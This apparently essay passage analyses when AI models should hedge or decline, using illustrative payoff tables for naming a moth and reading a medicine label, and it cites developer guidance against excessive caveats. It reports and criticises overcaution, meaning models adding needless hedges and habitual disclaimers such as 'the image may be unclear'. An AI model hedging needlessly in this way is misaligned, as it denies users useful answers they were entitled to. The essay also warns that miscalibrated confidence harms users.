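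OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. To work out how sure a model should be before it answers, we also need a value for each outcome. The values below are invented for illustration and follow OpenAI's order.

| Outcome | Naming a moth | Reading a medicine label |
|---|---|---|
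| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.5 | −4 |
| Confident and wrong | −2 | −10 |

If p is the chance of being right, hedging about the moth has an expected value of 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 38%. A confident answer is better than a hedged one when p is above 88%. For the medicine label, the two thresholds are 83% and 97%. A model that is 90% sure should therefore name the moth plainly but hedge about the label, and one that is 70% sure should hedge about the moth and decline to read the label.

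Unnecessary hedging makes an answer less useful even when it doesn't make it false. With a 95% chance of being right about the moth, a confident answer is worth 0.85 on average and a hedged one 0.735. With the medicine label, the hedged answer is worth more, at 0.56 compared with 0.45. These thresholds work only if the model's estimate of p is roughly calibrated, so a testimony norm can't replace calibration. A model that puts its chance of being right at 97% when it is right 60% of the time will confidently misread medicine labels.

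Both developers treat excessive hedging as a fault. In its Spec, OpenAI objects to a reply that calls a company's motives "all just speculation" when the model could have summarised published reports. Its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends, according to the release notes. OpenAI attributes the changes to feedback about tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. Such feedback can identify annoying caveats, but a user who doesn't know that a picture is ambiguous can't report that a necessary caveat is missing.

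*Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes a passage from Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card, under the heading "Excessive uncertainty about experiences", which notes that the model often hedges when asked about its own experiences. The essay asks whether such uncertainty reflects anything in the model or is a performance learned in training. The same question applies to the phrase "the image may be unclear". If a model adds it to descriptions of sharp and blurred pictures alike, it has learned a polite habit that doesn't help a user decide whether to take another photograph.
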